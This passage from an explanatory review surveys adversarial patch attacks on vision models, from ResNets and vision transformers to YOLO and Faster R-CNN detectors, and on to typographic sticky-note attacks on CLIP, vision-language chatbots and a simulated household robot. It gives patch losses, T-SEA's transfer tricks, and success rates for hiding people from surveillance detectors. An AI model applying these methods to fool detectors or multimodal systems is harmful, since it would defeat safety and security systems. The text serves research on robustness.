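ResNet-50 is about 13 points ahead of ResNet-18. If its fooling rate had stayed at 39.4%, its higher clean accuracy alone would have put it about 6 points ahead, so roughly half of the gap comes from greater resistance to the patch. DeiT-small is about 4 points ahead of DeiT-tiny, and around two thirds of that gap comes from higher clean accuracy.

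In Fu and colleagues' tests, the larger DeiT-B was much more robust than DeiT-S, but the larger ResNet-152 was no more robust than ResNet-50. Croce and Hein later fooled DeiT-B on every image using a patch in a fixed corner, so although extra size may make a network harder to attack, it doesn't prevent attacks from succeeding.

### More images and longer training

Zimmerli and colleagues offer the broadest evidence on the amount of training data. They tested 36 public models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and fitted this line to the average fooling rate:

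fooling rate = 55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀(number of training images)

The line gives a fooling rate of about 36% for a model trained on 1.2 million images and 27% for one trained on 1.2 billion. A thousand times as much data thus goes with a drop of about 9 points, while a tenfold increase in model size goes with a drop of 13.4 points. Both drops are in the fooling rate, so higher clean accuracy alone does not explain them.

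The effects of data and size are hard to separate, though, because the models trained on more images also tended to be larger (the correlation was 0.59). The models also differ in architecture and learning signal. The attacks were random changes, geometric patterns, pasted objects, natural corruptions and changes of style. None of them optimised a patch against the model, so the line can't predict how a model would do against an optimised patch.

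*Vision Transformers* did use optimised patches, but its comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of pretraining data. The paper attributes one ViT-B/16's greater robustness to pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset than the usual ImageNet. The attack succeeded on 40.04% of images for that model and 66.40% for another ViT-B/16, which the paper describes as trained on the usual ImageNet. But Google also pretrained the second model on ImageNet-21k, according to its model card, and then fine-tuned it on the smaller dataset.

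The attacks were also unequal, because the patch for the apparently more robust model was optimised for 3,024 steps and the patch for the other for 4,015. Both patches covered 30% to 60% of the image during testing, so much of their effect could have come from hiding the person the model was supposed to recognise.

The effect of longer training on patch robustness is even less clear. Bai and colleagues trained some networks for 300 epochs instead of 100, and ResNet-50 became more accurate on ordinary and unusual photographs, but they tested only the 100-epoch networks against patches.

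### Training a transformer to ignore damaged tokens

Instead of adding more varied images, a trainer can directly penalise a network for reacting to damage in a few tokens. Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions*, do this with a second, very small network that learns which tokens are the most harmful to lose. Each training step works as follows:

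1. The small network chooses 10% of the tokens in an image x.
2. Random noise replaces those tokens, giving a damaged image x̂.
3. The classifier processes both images, and the trainer measures how far apart their features are in every layer.
4. The classifier's weights change to reduce this distance and to classify the clean image correctly.
5. The small network's weights change to increase the distance, so that it finds more harmful tokens next time.

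For a classifier F with L layers and a small network C, the objective is

min over F, max over C of E[ L_ce(x) + λ L_align(x, x̂) ]

L_align(x, x̂) = (1/L) Σ_l ‖F_l(x) − F_l(x̂)‖²

L_ce is the usual classification loss, F_l(x) is the output of layer l, and λ sets the weight of the second term. This resembles adversarial training, but the adversary chooses only where to corrupt the image, and the corrupted pixels are random noise. Guo and colleagues chose noise because optimising the pixels with even five gradient steps would have made training take about five times as long.

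The method made attention more stable. In one example, when 10% of the tokens were damaged, the attention maps of RVT, a transformer designed for robustness, had an average similarity of only 0.43 to the originals. After the new training, the similarity was 0.91. On CIFAR-10 images with natural corruptions such as blur, accuracy rose from 92.35% to 94.14%. Accuracy on clean images rose by only 0.52 points, so most of this gain came from losing less accuracy under corruption.

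An example from Guo and colleagues shows a considerable difference between noise-filled tokens and adversarial ones, though they call the first a good proxy for the second. RVT gave one image's correct class a probability of 63.8%. Replacing a tenth of the image's tokens with noise lowered this to 17.3%, while optimising the pixels in the same tokens lowered it to 3.1%. They report gains on benchmarks of natural corruptions and unusual photographs, not optimised patches. A network that has learned to ignore noise in its most sensitive tokens might also resist an adversarial patch there, but an attacker could still look for pixels that it hasn't learned to ignore.

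## Which object detectors are easiest to fool?

No family of object detectors is consistently the easiest to fool. One-stage detectors such as YOLO do worse in some tests, and two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN do worse in others. The ranking can change with the attacker's aim, the model used to make the patch, and the measure of success.

### Hiding, inventing and relabelling objects

A patch can make a detector miss a real object, report one that isn't there, or give a real object the wrong label. According to *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, the first printed attacks of this kind used stop signs, and researchers made detectors miss real signs and report false ones. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) tested all three attacks on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and found relabelling much harder than the other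 two, probably because the patch has to change the label without removing the detector's box around the object.

A patch made for a classifier is of little use against an object detector. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) added Brown and colleagues' toaster patch to a photograph in *DPatch*, and Faster R-CNN still recognised every object. A classifier gives one answer per image, but Faster R-CNN evaluates about 20,000 regions. This makes objects hard to hide, as Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) explain in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, because a detector usually produces many overlapping candidate boxes for the same object and keeps only the most confident one. If the patch suppresses only that box, the next most confident takes its place, so the patch has to suppress them all.

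### Early detector patches and their losses

Liu and colleagues made the detector treat the patch as the only object in the scene. They minimised the detector's own training loss, but replaced the true answers with a false one:

min over P of E[ L(A(x, s, P); y_t, B_t) ]

A small adversarial patch in the corner of the image lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.1% to 0.98% and YOLO's from 65.7% to 1.85%.

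These results don't hold for real images. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) point out that Liu and colleagues never limited the patch to valid colours. With that limit, the method was much less effective against YOLOv3. Lee and Kolter attribute this to the method's loss, which falls as soon as the detector recognises the patch, even if it still detects everything else. This happens because the false box lies in a single cell of the detector's output grid.

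Their alternative was to maximise the loss for the true boxes and labels, so that every cell with a real object counts. The table shows mAP in percent on the validation photographs of COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The detector discarded boxes below the confidence in the column heading:

| Patch on YOLOv3 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 50.3 | 40.9 |
| DPatch, valid colours | 39.6 | 34.7 | 26.8 |
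| Lee and Kolter | 13.8 | 10.4 | 7.2 |

The patches were 80 to 120 pixels wide in a 416×416 image, or about 4% to 8% of the area, and were placed at random positions. They didn't have to touch the objects they hid from the detector. Lee and Kolter also printed a patch and held it up to a webcam, and it stopped YOLOv3 from detecting other objects. They give no success counts, and the patch had less effect on distant objects.

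Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, put the patch on the person they wanted to hide. Their target was YOLOv2, which divides a 416×416 image into a 13×13 grid and predicts five candidate boxes per cell, or 845 in all. Each candidate has an objectness score, which is the estimated probability that the box contains any object, and a separate score for each class. The attacker minimises

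L = α L_nps + β L_tv + L_obj

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. L_nps is high when the patch contains colours that a printer can't reproduce, and L_tv is high when neighbouring pixels differ sharply. The weights α and β balance the three terms.

Thys and colleagues also tried minimising the "person" score, or the product of the two scores, instead of objectness. They measured recall as the share of people YOLOv2 found without a patch that it still detected with one. Recall was 87.1% with random noise, 77.6% when they minimised the person score, 39.3% for the product and 26.5% for objectness alone. Minimising the person score tended to make YOLOv2 classify the person as something else, and one of the patches came to look like a teddy bear.

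Their loss works on only one candidate at a time. Wu and colleagues instead penalised every candidate with a score above −1, where a positive score means that the detector sees an object:

L_obj = E[ Σ_i max(S_i + 1, 0)² ]

Suppose four candidates overlap a person and score 2, 0.5, −0.5 and −3. Their contributions are 9, 2.25, 0.25 and 0, so the attacker focuses on lowering the first score but also lowers the second and third, since those candidates could replace the first. The attacker can ignore the fourth because its score is already low enough.

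### One-stage against two-stage detectors

Wu and colleagues used this loss for one of the first broad comparisons of detectors. They optimised each patch on 10,000 COCO photographs of people and pasted it onto every person in the test images. The table shows average precision for detecting people, in percent. Both versions of Faster R-CNN have a ResNet-50 backbone, but C4 uses features at one resolution and FPN uses features at several.

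| Patch | Faster R-CNN, C4 | Faster R-CNN, FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Plain grey | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| Made on Faster R-CNN, C4 | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| Made on Faster R-CNN, FPN | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| Made on YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| Made on YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |

The YOLO models look weaker when each detector is tested with the patch made to attack it. But the YOLOv2 patch was more effective against both versions of Faster R-CNN than the patches made to attack them, so the white-box attack on Faster R-CNN was far from the strongest possible. The YOLO patches also transferred to Faster R-CNN better than the Faster R-CNN patches transferred to the YOLO models.

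*T-SEA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found good transfer in the other direction. It compared eight detectors, first using patches made with the method of Thys and colleagues. The patch made on Faster R-CNN transferred best, lowering the average mAP of the other seven detectors to 26.8%. Patches made on the six YOLO models left averages between 36% and 62%.

Huang and colleagues then improved transfer without using extra detectors. They treated a patch that works on only one model like a network that has memorised its training data, and borrowed the usual remedies. Each training round of T-SEA works as follows:

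1. Slightly crop, rotate, flip and recolour the training photographs.
2. Use the detector to find people, and paste the current patch onto the centre of each one.
3. Nine times out of ten, cover a random square of the patch with grey, so that the attack can't depend on one small area.
4. Run the images through a randomly altered version of the detector.
5. Average the confidence of the objects it still finds, and adjust the patch to lower that average.

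The random alteration in step 4 applies to residual blocks, the parts of a network that add their result F(z) to their input z. T-SEA changes the output to

z + (β + α − βα) F(z)

β is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and α is a random number between 0 and 2. When β is 1, the factor in front of F(z) is 1 and the block works normally. When β is 0, the factor is α, so the block contributes anything from nothing to twice its usual amount. The patch therefore meets a slightly different network each time.

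For patches made on YOLOv5, the combined changes lowered the average mAP on the other seven detectors from 48.3% to 19.6%. Of the individual changes, covering part of the patch lowered it the most, to 32.5%.

The next table shows the eight detectors' scores on 288 photographs from INRIA, a collection of pedestrian images. Scores are mAP in percent, with each detector's own output on clean images counted as 100. The last column averages each detector's scores against the seven T-SEA patches made on the other detectors.

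| Detector | Grey patch | Own patch, Thys and colleagues' method | Own patch, T-SEA | Patches from other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 67.8 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 21.4 |
| YOLOv3 | 76.2 | 13.9 | 5.8 | 22.1 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 80.7 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| YOLOv4 | 75.2 | 19.7 | 4.2 | 31.5 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 76.9 | 14.5 | 4.1 | 17.3 |
| YOLOv5 | 81.9 | 13.4 | 1.4 | 31.0 |
| SSD (one-stage) | 72.1 | 15.1 | 5.1 | 37.8 |
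| Faster R-CNN (two-stage) | 61.8 | 8.6 | 3.1 | 30.2 |

With T-SEA, every detector falls below 6% when attacked with a patch trained on it, and Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, is in the middle. Against patches trained on other detectors, Faster R-CNN does about as well as YOLOv4 and YOLOv5. SSD is the hardest to fool with these transferred patches and the two small YOLO models are the easiest, yet all three are one-stage detectors. The number of stages therefore explains very little here.

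In Wu and colleagues' test, a non-adversarial grey patch lowered Faster R-CNN's score the most, leaving its two versions with about 60% of their average precision, compared with 75% to 80% for the YOLO models. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* also found that random noise hurt Faster R-CNN much more than YOLOv5. When an adversarial patch lowers Faster R-CNN's score, more of the damage may therefore come from covering the object than with the YOLO models.

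A recent claim that Faster R-CNN is more robust also calls for caution. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports an attack that left Faster R-CNN with 28.40% mAP on INRIA, compared with 0.89% to 18.87% for YOLO detectors. But T-SEA had already reduced Faster R-CNN to 3.1% on the same dataset, so the higher figure probably has more to do with the attack than with the detector. Changing the backbone's pretraining doesn't seem to help much. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) used T-SEA on Faster R-CNN with seven self-supervised backbones and one supervised backbone, and all lost 75% to 85% of their mAP.

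### Detectors with transformers

T-SEA's tests didn't include a transformer, and its method of randomly altering residual blocks can't be applied directly to one. Lovisotto and colleagues had already shown that a small corner patch could disable DETR, but they didn't compare DETR's vulnerability with that of other detectors.

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, did make that comparison, on traffic signs. They trained Faster R-CNN, the one-stage YOLOF and DINO on the same data. DINO is a successor of DETR and has nothing to do with the self-supervised training method of the same name. Their benchmark contains 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs. The attacker had full access to each detector and made one patch for each of 100 sign types, using five photographs per type. The small patch was 10×10 inches, the medium one 10×20 inches, and the large attack used two medium patches.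 All figures are in percent:

| Patch | Faster R-CNN, signs missed | Faster R-CNN, mAP | YOLOF, signs missed | YOLOF, mAP | DINO, signs missed | DINO, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 72.9 | 18.5 | 54.8 | 14.1 | 68.2 |
| Small | 15.4 | 59.4 | 33.7 | 43.5 | 32.0 | 60.4 |
| Medium | 22.4 | 46.5 | 42.7 | 36.6 | 35.4 | 52.6 |
| Large | 50.0 | 18.2 | 72.8 | 19.4 | 62.8 | 39.5 |

Which detector is easiest to fool depends on the measure. At every patch size, Faster R-CNN had the smallest rise in missed signs but the largest fall in mAP. DINO had the smallest fall in mAP.

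The detectors also ranked differently in a simpler version of the benchmark, which groups the signs into 11 classes by shape and size. In that version, a small patch hid or relabelled 28% of the signs that DINO had found, compared with 39% for each of the other two. In the version with 100 types, a small patch made DINO lose roughly 21% of the signs it had found and Faster R-CNN only 12%. The attacker had 50 photographs per class in the simpler version and five in the other, which may have affected the detectors differently.

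More recent work doesn't settle the ranking. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) tested an attack on YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and the transformer YOLOS, and described the effect as strong on the first two and substantial on YOLOS. The attack uses only the detector's scores, so a transformer that is more robust to it than other detectors might not be more robust to an attacker with access to gradients.

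Training also affects robustness, which makes detectors harder to compare. *PBCAT* (2025) reports that training on patches made Faster R-CNN, the one-stage FCOS, and DN-DETR (another successor of DETR) more robust. But in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), similar training restored only part of YOLOv10's performance when the attacker optimised new patches against the trained model.

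### How average precision can mislead

Average precision can fall sharply even if the patch hides nobody. Suppose a scene contains four people and the detector finds all four with no false boxes, so average precision is 1. If a patch adds three false boxes, all more confident than the true ones, the precisions at the four people become 1/4, 2/5, 3/6 and 4/7, and average precision drops to 0.43. A patch that hides two of the four people and adds no false boxes does less damage by this measure, leaving average precision at 0.50.

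Wu and colleagues saw this effect when people wore adversarial shirts. The detectors often still found the wearer, but with several fragmented boxes, which lowered average precision more than it raised the attack's success rate. In Hingun and colleagues' test, Faster R-CNN had the largest fall in mAP but the smallest rise in missed signs, which extra boxes or changes in confidence could also explain.

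Average precision can also understate an attack's effect. If a patch lowers the confidence of all four people from 0.9 to 0.35 and adds no false boxes, average precision stays at 1, because it depends only on how the boxes rank by confidence. A security camera that raises an alarm at 0.4 would miss all four people, while one set to 0.3 would miss nobody. Thys and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 for their recall figures. In Lee and Kolter's results, raising the threshold from 0.001 to 0.5 lowered YOLOv3's mAP by 14.5 points even without an attack.

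The confidence threshold can determine whether a patch counts as relabelling an object or hiding it. In one example from *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, a printed patch changed YOLO's top prediction from "bicycle" at 0.95 to "motorbike" at 0.36. This counts as relabelling at a threshold of 0.3, but as hiding at 0.5, because the "motorbike" prediction is then discarded.

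Success rates are also hard to interpret without knowing how often the detector misses objects when there is no patch. In *IPG*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) report that a single patch had a 66.9% success rate against YOLOv5, counting any labelled object the detector missed as a success. But their YOLOv5 had a recall of 59.6% on clean images. If the attack test used a similar threshold, the detector would have missed about 40% of the objects without the patch.

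### From rendered patches to printed ones

Many digital tests paste a bright, flat square onto an image and ignore the lighting in the scene. Hingun and colleagues measured how much this exaggerates the threat. In their synthetic test, they pasted a clean drawing of a sign, with its patch, onto random backgrounds. In the realistic test, they fitted the patch to the angle and lighting of a real sign in a photograph. These are the shares of detected signs that the patch hid or relabelled, in percent, for the version with 11 classes:

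| Patch | Faster R-CNN, synthetic | Faster R-CNN, realistic | YOLOF, synthetic | YOLOF, realistic | DINO, synthetic | DINO, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 73.1 | 39.2 | 88.6 | 38.9 | 56.9 | 28.0 |
| Medium | 88.3 | 56.1 | 91.1 | 52.8 | 72.6 | 38.4 |
| Large | 99.6 | 82.0 | 100.0 | 86.1 | 96.4 | 83.5 |

YOLOF looked much less robust than Faster R-CNN in the synthetic test with small patches, but the two were equally robust in the realistic one. With large patches, the differences between the three detectors nearly disappeared.

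Lighting mattered more than angle. Hingun and colleagues adjusted every pixel value P of the patch with the formula

P′ = αP + β

α sets the contrast and β the brightness, and both come from the colours of the real sign. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, a patch that ranged from 0 (black) to 1 (white) now ranges from 0.1 to 0.6, so the attacker's pattern is much fainter. Without this step, the success rate rose by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. The researchers chose their rendering method by comparing it with 44 pairs of photographs of real signs, taken with and without a printed patch.

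One study of patches on road signs concludes that they are less effective than people had thought. That is fair for small patches, but large ones succeeded more than 80% of the time in the realistic test. The study's text also understates the effect of small patches in the version with 11 classes. It reports a rise of 8 to 12 points in missed signs, but the study's table shows 23 to 31.

For patches that someone actually printed and photographed, the largest of these tests is by Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 phone photographs of 60 patches in public places, indoors and outdoors. Each patch was 10 inches across and aimed to make a detector report an object that wasn't there, such as an apple or a person. The researchers counted any box that overlapped the patch slightly, had a confidence above 0.3 and wasn't more than twice the patch's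 size. The table shows how often each detector's own patches succeeded, in percent:

| Detector | Photographs | Chosen class, digital | Chosen class, photographed | Any class, digital | Any class, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 344 | 50 | 17 | 89 | 43 |
| SSD | 331 | 23 | 6 | 70 | 20 |
| RetinaNet | 336 | 39 | 3 | 78 | 29 |

Here the two-stage detector, Faster R-CNN, is the easiest to fool. When patches made on it were applied digitally to images for two one-stage detectors, they produced the chosen class on 37% of images with RetinaNet but only 4% with SSD. RetinaNet shares Faster R-CNN's ResNet-50 backbone, while SSD uses the smaller MobileNet. This suggests that a shared backbone can matter more for transfer than the number of stages.

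Patch size, as well as printing, contributed to the drop from the digital results. The digital patches covered 5% to 25% of the image, but the photographed ones usually covered about 2%. Among patches that covered less than 10%, Faster R-CNN reported the chosen class on 7% of 100 digital images and 15% of 333 photographs. In the 11 photographs where its patch covered 10% or more, it reported the chosen class every time. An attacker who can get the patch close to the camera may therefore have a much higher success rate than the average.

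The figures for "any class" probably include some ordinary mistakes. The detectors often labelled square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts or frisbees. Braunegg and colleagues didn't photograph plain coloured cards for comparison, so it's unclear how many of these errors would have happened without an adversarial pattern.

Wu and colleagues did include such controls when they tried to hide people. They took 630 photographs at 15 locations, some without a poster and the rest with one of ten posters at two distances and two heights. The YOLOv2 patch lowered average precision the most. The same poster worked poorly upside down, which shows that the pattern mattered and not just the covered area. Faster R-CNN with FPN was the most robust detector and FCOS the most vulnerable, although nobody had optimised a patch on FCOS.

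The ranking of detectors changed again when the patterns were printed on clothing. Wu and colleagues took 360 photographs of a person wearing printed shirts at ten locations and found that FCOS was now quite robust. Shirts with the YOLOv2 pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time but didn't work well on other detectors. With about 40 photographs per shirt, a 50% success rate has a standard error of around 8 percentage points, so small differences between shirts could easily be due to chance.

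*3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) reports higher rates for clothes designed to allow for folds and body shape. The attack on YOLOv2 succeeded in 86.56% of digital tests, up to 100% of physical tests with a person standing still, and up to 77% with a person moving. The physical rates are from the best conditions, so the 100% doesn't show that printing made the patch stronger.

To find out why patches become less effective when printed, Wu and colleagues printed 20 photographs of people, laid small paper patches on top and photographed the result. There was no cloth to fold and the prints were very accurate, but the patches worked only slightly better than the large posters. They concluded that most of the loss probably comes from the camera, through pixelation, compression and automatic image processing.

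## Does pretraining without labels or with text change vulnerability?

Pretraining without labels doesn't reliably make a model harder to fool with a patch. Pretraining on images with captions adds a weakness, because the model learns to read and a handwritten word can then act as a patch.

### Learning without labels

Contrastive methods of self-supervised learning, such as SimCLR and MoCo, make two altered versions of each photograph. For one such pair, the loss is

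L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ_k exp(s_k/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the features of the two versions, s_k is the similarity to another photograph k, and τ is a temperature. The loss is low only if the two versions resemble each other much more than they resemble other photographs.

Self-distillation methods such as BYOL and DINO train a student network to match the output of a teacher network on a different version of the same image, without comparing it to other photographs. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. In masked reconstruction, the network sees only some of an image's tokens and learns to fill in the rest. The best-known example is the masked autoencoder (MAE).

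A developer who builds a classifier or detector on such a backbone either freezes the backbone or fine-tunes it, training it further along with the new layers.

### Eight backbones in one detector

Çağatan and colleagues built Faster R-CNN detectors with eight ResNet-50 backbones, seven self-supervised and one supervised, all pretrained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images. They attacked each detector with seven versions of T-SEA, which differ in how they optimise the patch.

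The table shows mAP in percent. "Mean" is the average over the seven versions, and "worst" is the score under the most damaging one.

| Backbone | INRIA frozen, clean | Mean | Worst | INRIA fine-tuned, mean | COCO frozen, clean | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 86.1 | 18.0 | 0.6 | 9.9 | 37.0 | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| SimCLR | 87.7 | 13.1 | 0.8 | 14.6 | 32.2 | 12.8 | 11.7 |
| MoCoV3 | 87.4 | 18.4 | 2.0 | 21.7 | 40.5 | 17.9 | 15.3 |
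| BYOL | 87.4 | 17.1 | 0.6 | 19.9 | 39.5 | 17.9 | 16.4 |
| DINO | 87.6 | 22.0 | 1.0 | 18.7 | 38.6 | 16.3 | 11.1 |
| SwAV | 86.6 | 20.5 | 1.1 | 22.7 | 38.5 | 16.9 | 13.8 |
| Barlow Twins | 88.4 | 21.9 | 1.8 | 21.5 | 37.9 | 18.8 | 15.8 |
| VICReg | 88.4 | 14.0 | 0.4 | 16.7 | 38.6 | 16.5 | 13.4 |

With frozen backbones on INRIA, the supervised model's mean is in the middle. The means are a poor guide because they mix strong attacks with very weak ones. One attack hardly worked and left every detector with 75% to 83%. Another left DINO with 54.9% and SimCLR with 6.8%, and that gap accounts for about 7 of the 9 points between their means. A real attacker would use the most effective attack, which left no backbone with more than about 2%.

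After fine-tuning on INRIA, the supervised detector has by far the lowest mean, but this again comes from the two weakest versions. Without them, it averages 2.0%, slightly more than SimCLR's 1.9%.

The COCO results are better evidence for self-supervision. Even under the most damaging attack, the supervised model did worst, keeping 24% of its clean score, while the self-supervised models kept between 29% and 42%. Çağatan and colleagues interpret this as an inherent benefit of self-supervised pretraining. But they tested only one supervised backbone and note that self-supervised models usually train for longer, so the advantage could come from the training recipe.

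### The ImageNet results are about noise

The same paper concludes from ImageNet tests that self-supervised models are more robust than supervised ones at classification. Those tests didn't use adversarial patches, and most of the 34 attacks spread small changes over the whole image.

Even there, not every self-supervised model did better than the supervised one. Averaged over all the attacks, MoCoV3 lost 46% of its accuracy, the supervised model 55% and SwAV 57%. Pixle, one of the few attacks that change only a small number of pixels, left the supervised model with 23.2% accuracy, compared with 17.0% for SwAV and 31.5% for MoCoV3.

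Models within one paradigm can also differ more than models from different paradigms. The three versions of MoCo lost 71%, 52% and 46% of their accuracy, a wider range than across all eight backbones. Architecture also matters, but its effect is inconsistent. DINO lost less accuracy with a large vision transformer than with a ResNet (42% versus 55%), while MoCoV3 lost more with a transformer (51% or 61%, depending on its size, versus 46%).

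Fine-tuning can reverse the robustness ranking. On CIFAR-10, under a simple one-step noise attack with the backbone frozen, the supervised model lost the least accuracy of the eight models (53%) and SwAV lost the most (79%). After fine-tuning, SwAV lost the least (17%) and the supervised model the most (35%). The measured robustness of a pretrained backbone may therefore be a poor predictor of the robustness of a model built from it.

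Other noise studies don't show a clear winner either. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (Rando, Naimi and colleagues, 2022) compared a DINO ViT-B/16 with a supervised one on the same test. Under very faint noise, DINO kept 56.8% accuracy and the supervised model 47.7%, but under stronger noise they kept 0.0% and 0.7%, respectively. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (2023) found MAE much less robust than related pretraining methods, but Çağatan and colleagues found neither MAE nor DINOv2 consistently strong or weak.

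Pretraining may matter more for transfer. Adversarial noise that Rando and colleagues generated on the DINO ViT-B/16 reduced accuracy to 5.2% on a smaller DINO transformer and 31.4% on the supervised ViT-B/16. The supervised model had the same architecture as the source, so sharing a training method seems to have helped the attack more than sharing an architecture did. These experiments do not show that patches behave the same way.

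### Four transformers and a patch over a person

DINO did comparatively well in Faster R-CNN but worst of all in *Vision Transformers*, the 2025 study of patches with realistic fabric creases. The researchers cut 25,000 pictures from COCO photographs, balanced between people and other things, and used 20,000 of them to fine-tune four ViT-B/16 models to decide whether a picture showed a person. They froze the first eight of each model's twelve layers, then attacked each model with its own patch.

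| Model | Pretraining | People missed with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Google ViT, ImageNet-21k version | Labels | 40.04% |
| Google ViT, ImageNet version | Labels | 66.40% |
| DINOv3 | Self-supervision | 65.17% |
| DINO | Self-supervision | 99.97% |

The supervised models average 53% and the self-supervised ones 83%. However, the two supervised models differ by 26 points and the two self-supervised ones by 35, so the gaps within each group are about as large as the gap between the groups. The paper suggests that self-distillation may have made DINO more vulnerable, but DINOv3 also uses self-distillation, and its figure is almost the same as one of the supervised models'.

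The DINOv3 figure is also hard to interpret. The paper counts every missed person as a success for the attacker, including people the model would have missed anyway. In the fine-tuning results, DINOv3 found 68.6% of the people in clean pictures, which would mean it missed about 31% without any patch. The paper also gives DINOv3's clean accuracy as 81.0% in one place and 94.2% in another, without explaining the difference.

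This particular DINO classifier was very easy to fool, but the experiment can't show that self-supervision was the reason. It used one patch per model and one random seed, and it didn't test a random patch of the same size.

### When a written word is the patch

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from images paired with captions. It consists of an image encoder E_I and a text encoder E_T, which turn an image and a text into vectors of the same length. According to *ATAC* (2025), the original model trained on 400 million pairs. Training makes matching images and captions similar and mismatched ones dissimilar. To classify an image x, the user writes a caption t_k for each class, such as "a photo of a clock", and CLIP picks the closest:

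predicted class = argmax over k of cos(E_I(x), E_T(t_k))

Small differences in similarity can decide the answer. CLIP usually multiplies the similarities by about 100 before turning them into probabilities. If an image has a similarity of 0.23 to "clock" and 0.25 to "taxi", the probabilities are 12% and 88%.

An attacker can create such a difference by writing "taxi" on a note next to the clock. Goh and colleagues described these typographic attacks in 2021, as *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) recounts. The attacker doesn't need gradients, access to the model or optimisation. The attack works because training on captions gives a picture of a taxi and the word "taxi" similar vectors.

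*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on 99 models. Nine people photographed everyday objects next to sticky notes with unrelated handwritten words, producing 1,162 images with 660 different objects. For the control images, the researchers painted over the word in the colour of the note but left the note in the picture, so any fall in accuracy comes from the writing and not from the covered area. Many patch studies lack this control.

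Each model had to choose between the object's name and the written word. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy, and anything lower means the model usually chose the written word. Accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on average. This test probably makes the attack look stronger than it would be in an ordinary task, where the attacker's word may not be among the possible answers.

The table shows some of the results, as accuracy in percent. SigLIP is a later relative of CLIP with a different loss.

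| Encoder | Training data | Word painted over | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 97.8 | 36.6 | 22.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.1 | 40.1 | 26.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | CommonPool XL | 99.5 | 74.7 | 68.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 98.5 | 74.7 | 56.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7 | 69.2 | 52.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | LAION-2B | 99.1 | 61.9 | 47.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 99.4 | 70.9 | 58.9 |
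| ViT-B/16, SigLIP | WebLI | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |

Training data matters far more than architecture here. OpenAI's ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and its ViT-L/14, a transformer, did almost equally badly. The same ViT-L/14 architecture did 35 points better when trained on a different collection of images and captions. Model size has no consistent effect among the four LAION-2B models.

Westerhoff and colleagues also compared ten versions of ViT-B/16 that differed in their training data. Accuracy with the handwritten word ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%. The version trained on the large DataComp collection scored 80.1% and the one trained on the extra-large collection scored 68.4%, so the version with more data was more vulnerable. This is plausibly because a model trained on more captioned images learns to read better. How developers select the images may also matter. Some keep images that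 an existing CLIP model scores as a good match for their captions, which would favour images that contain their caption as text.

### From the encoder to chatbots and robots

Many language models that accept images use a CLIP-type encoder and inherit part of its weakness. The LLaVA models in the *SCAM* tests all use OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at a higher resolution. On its own, this encoder scored 33.9% with the handwritten words. Accuracy rose to 58% with language models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and to 85% with one of 34 billion. Since the encoder was the same, the larger language model must have made better use of its output, perhaps by separating the text of a note from the object next to it. GPT-4o (2024) scored 96.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) scored 91.1%.

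Iranmanesh and Liu attacked a simulated household robot by placing stickers in its rooms. Each sticker named the object the robot had to fetch. If CLIP mistook a labelled object for the target, the robot stored the error in its map of the room and could then pick up and deliver the wrong object, even after the sticker was out of sight. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 episodes.

This failure rate covers only the 59 of 1,199 episodes in which the researchers could attribute failures to the sticker, so it doesn't represent household robots in general. The researchers also added a CLIP encoder that could overrule the robot's original detector, because that detector wasn't susceptible to written words. The experiment shows how far an error can spread in a robot that relies on CLIP.

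### Switching off the ability to read

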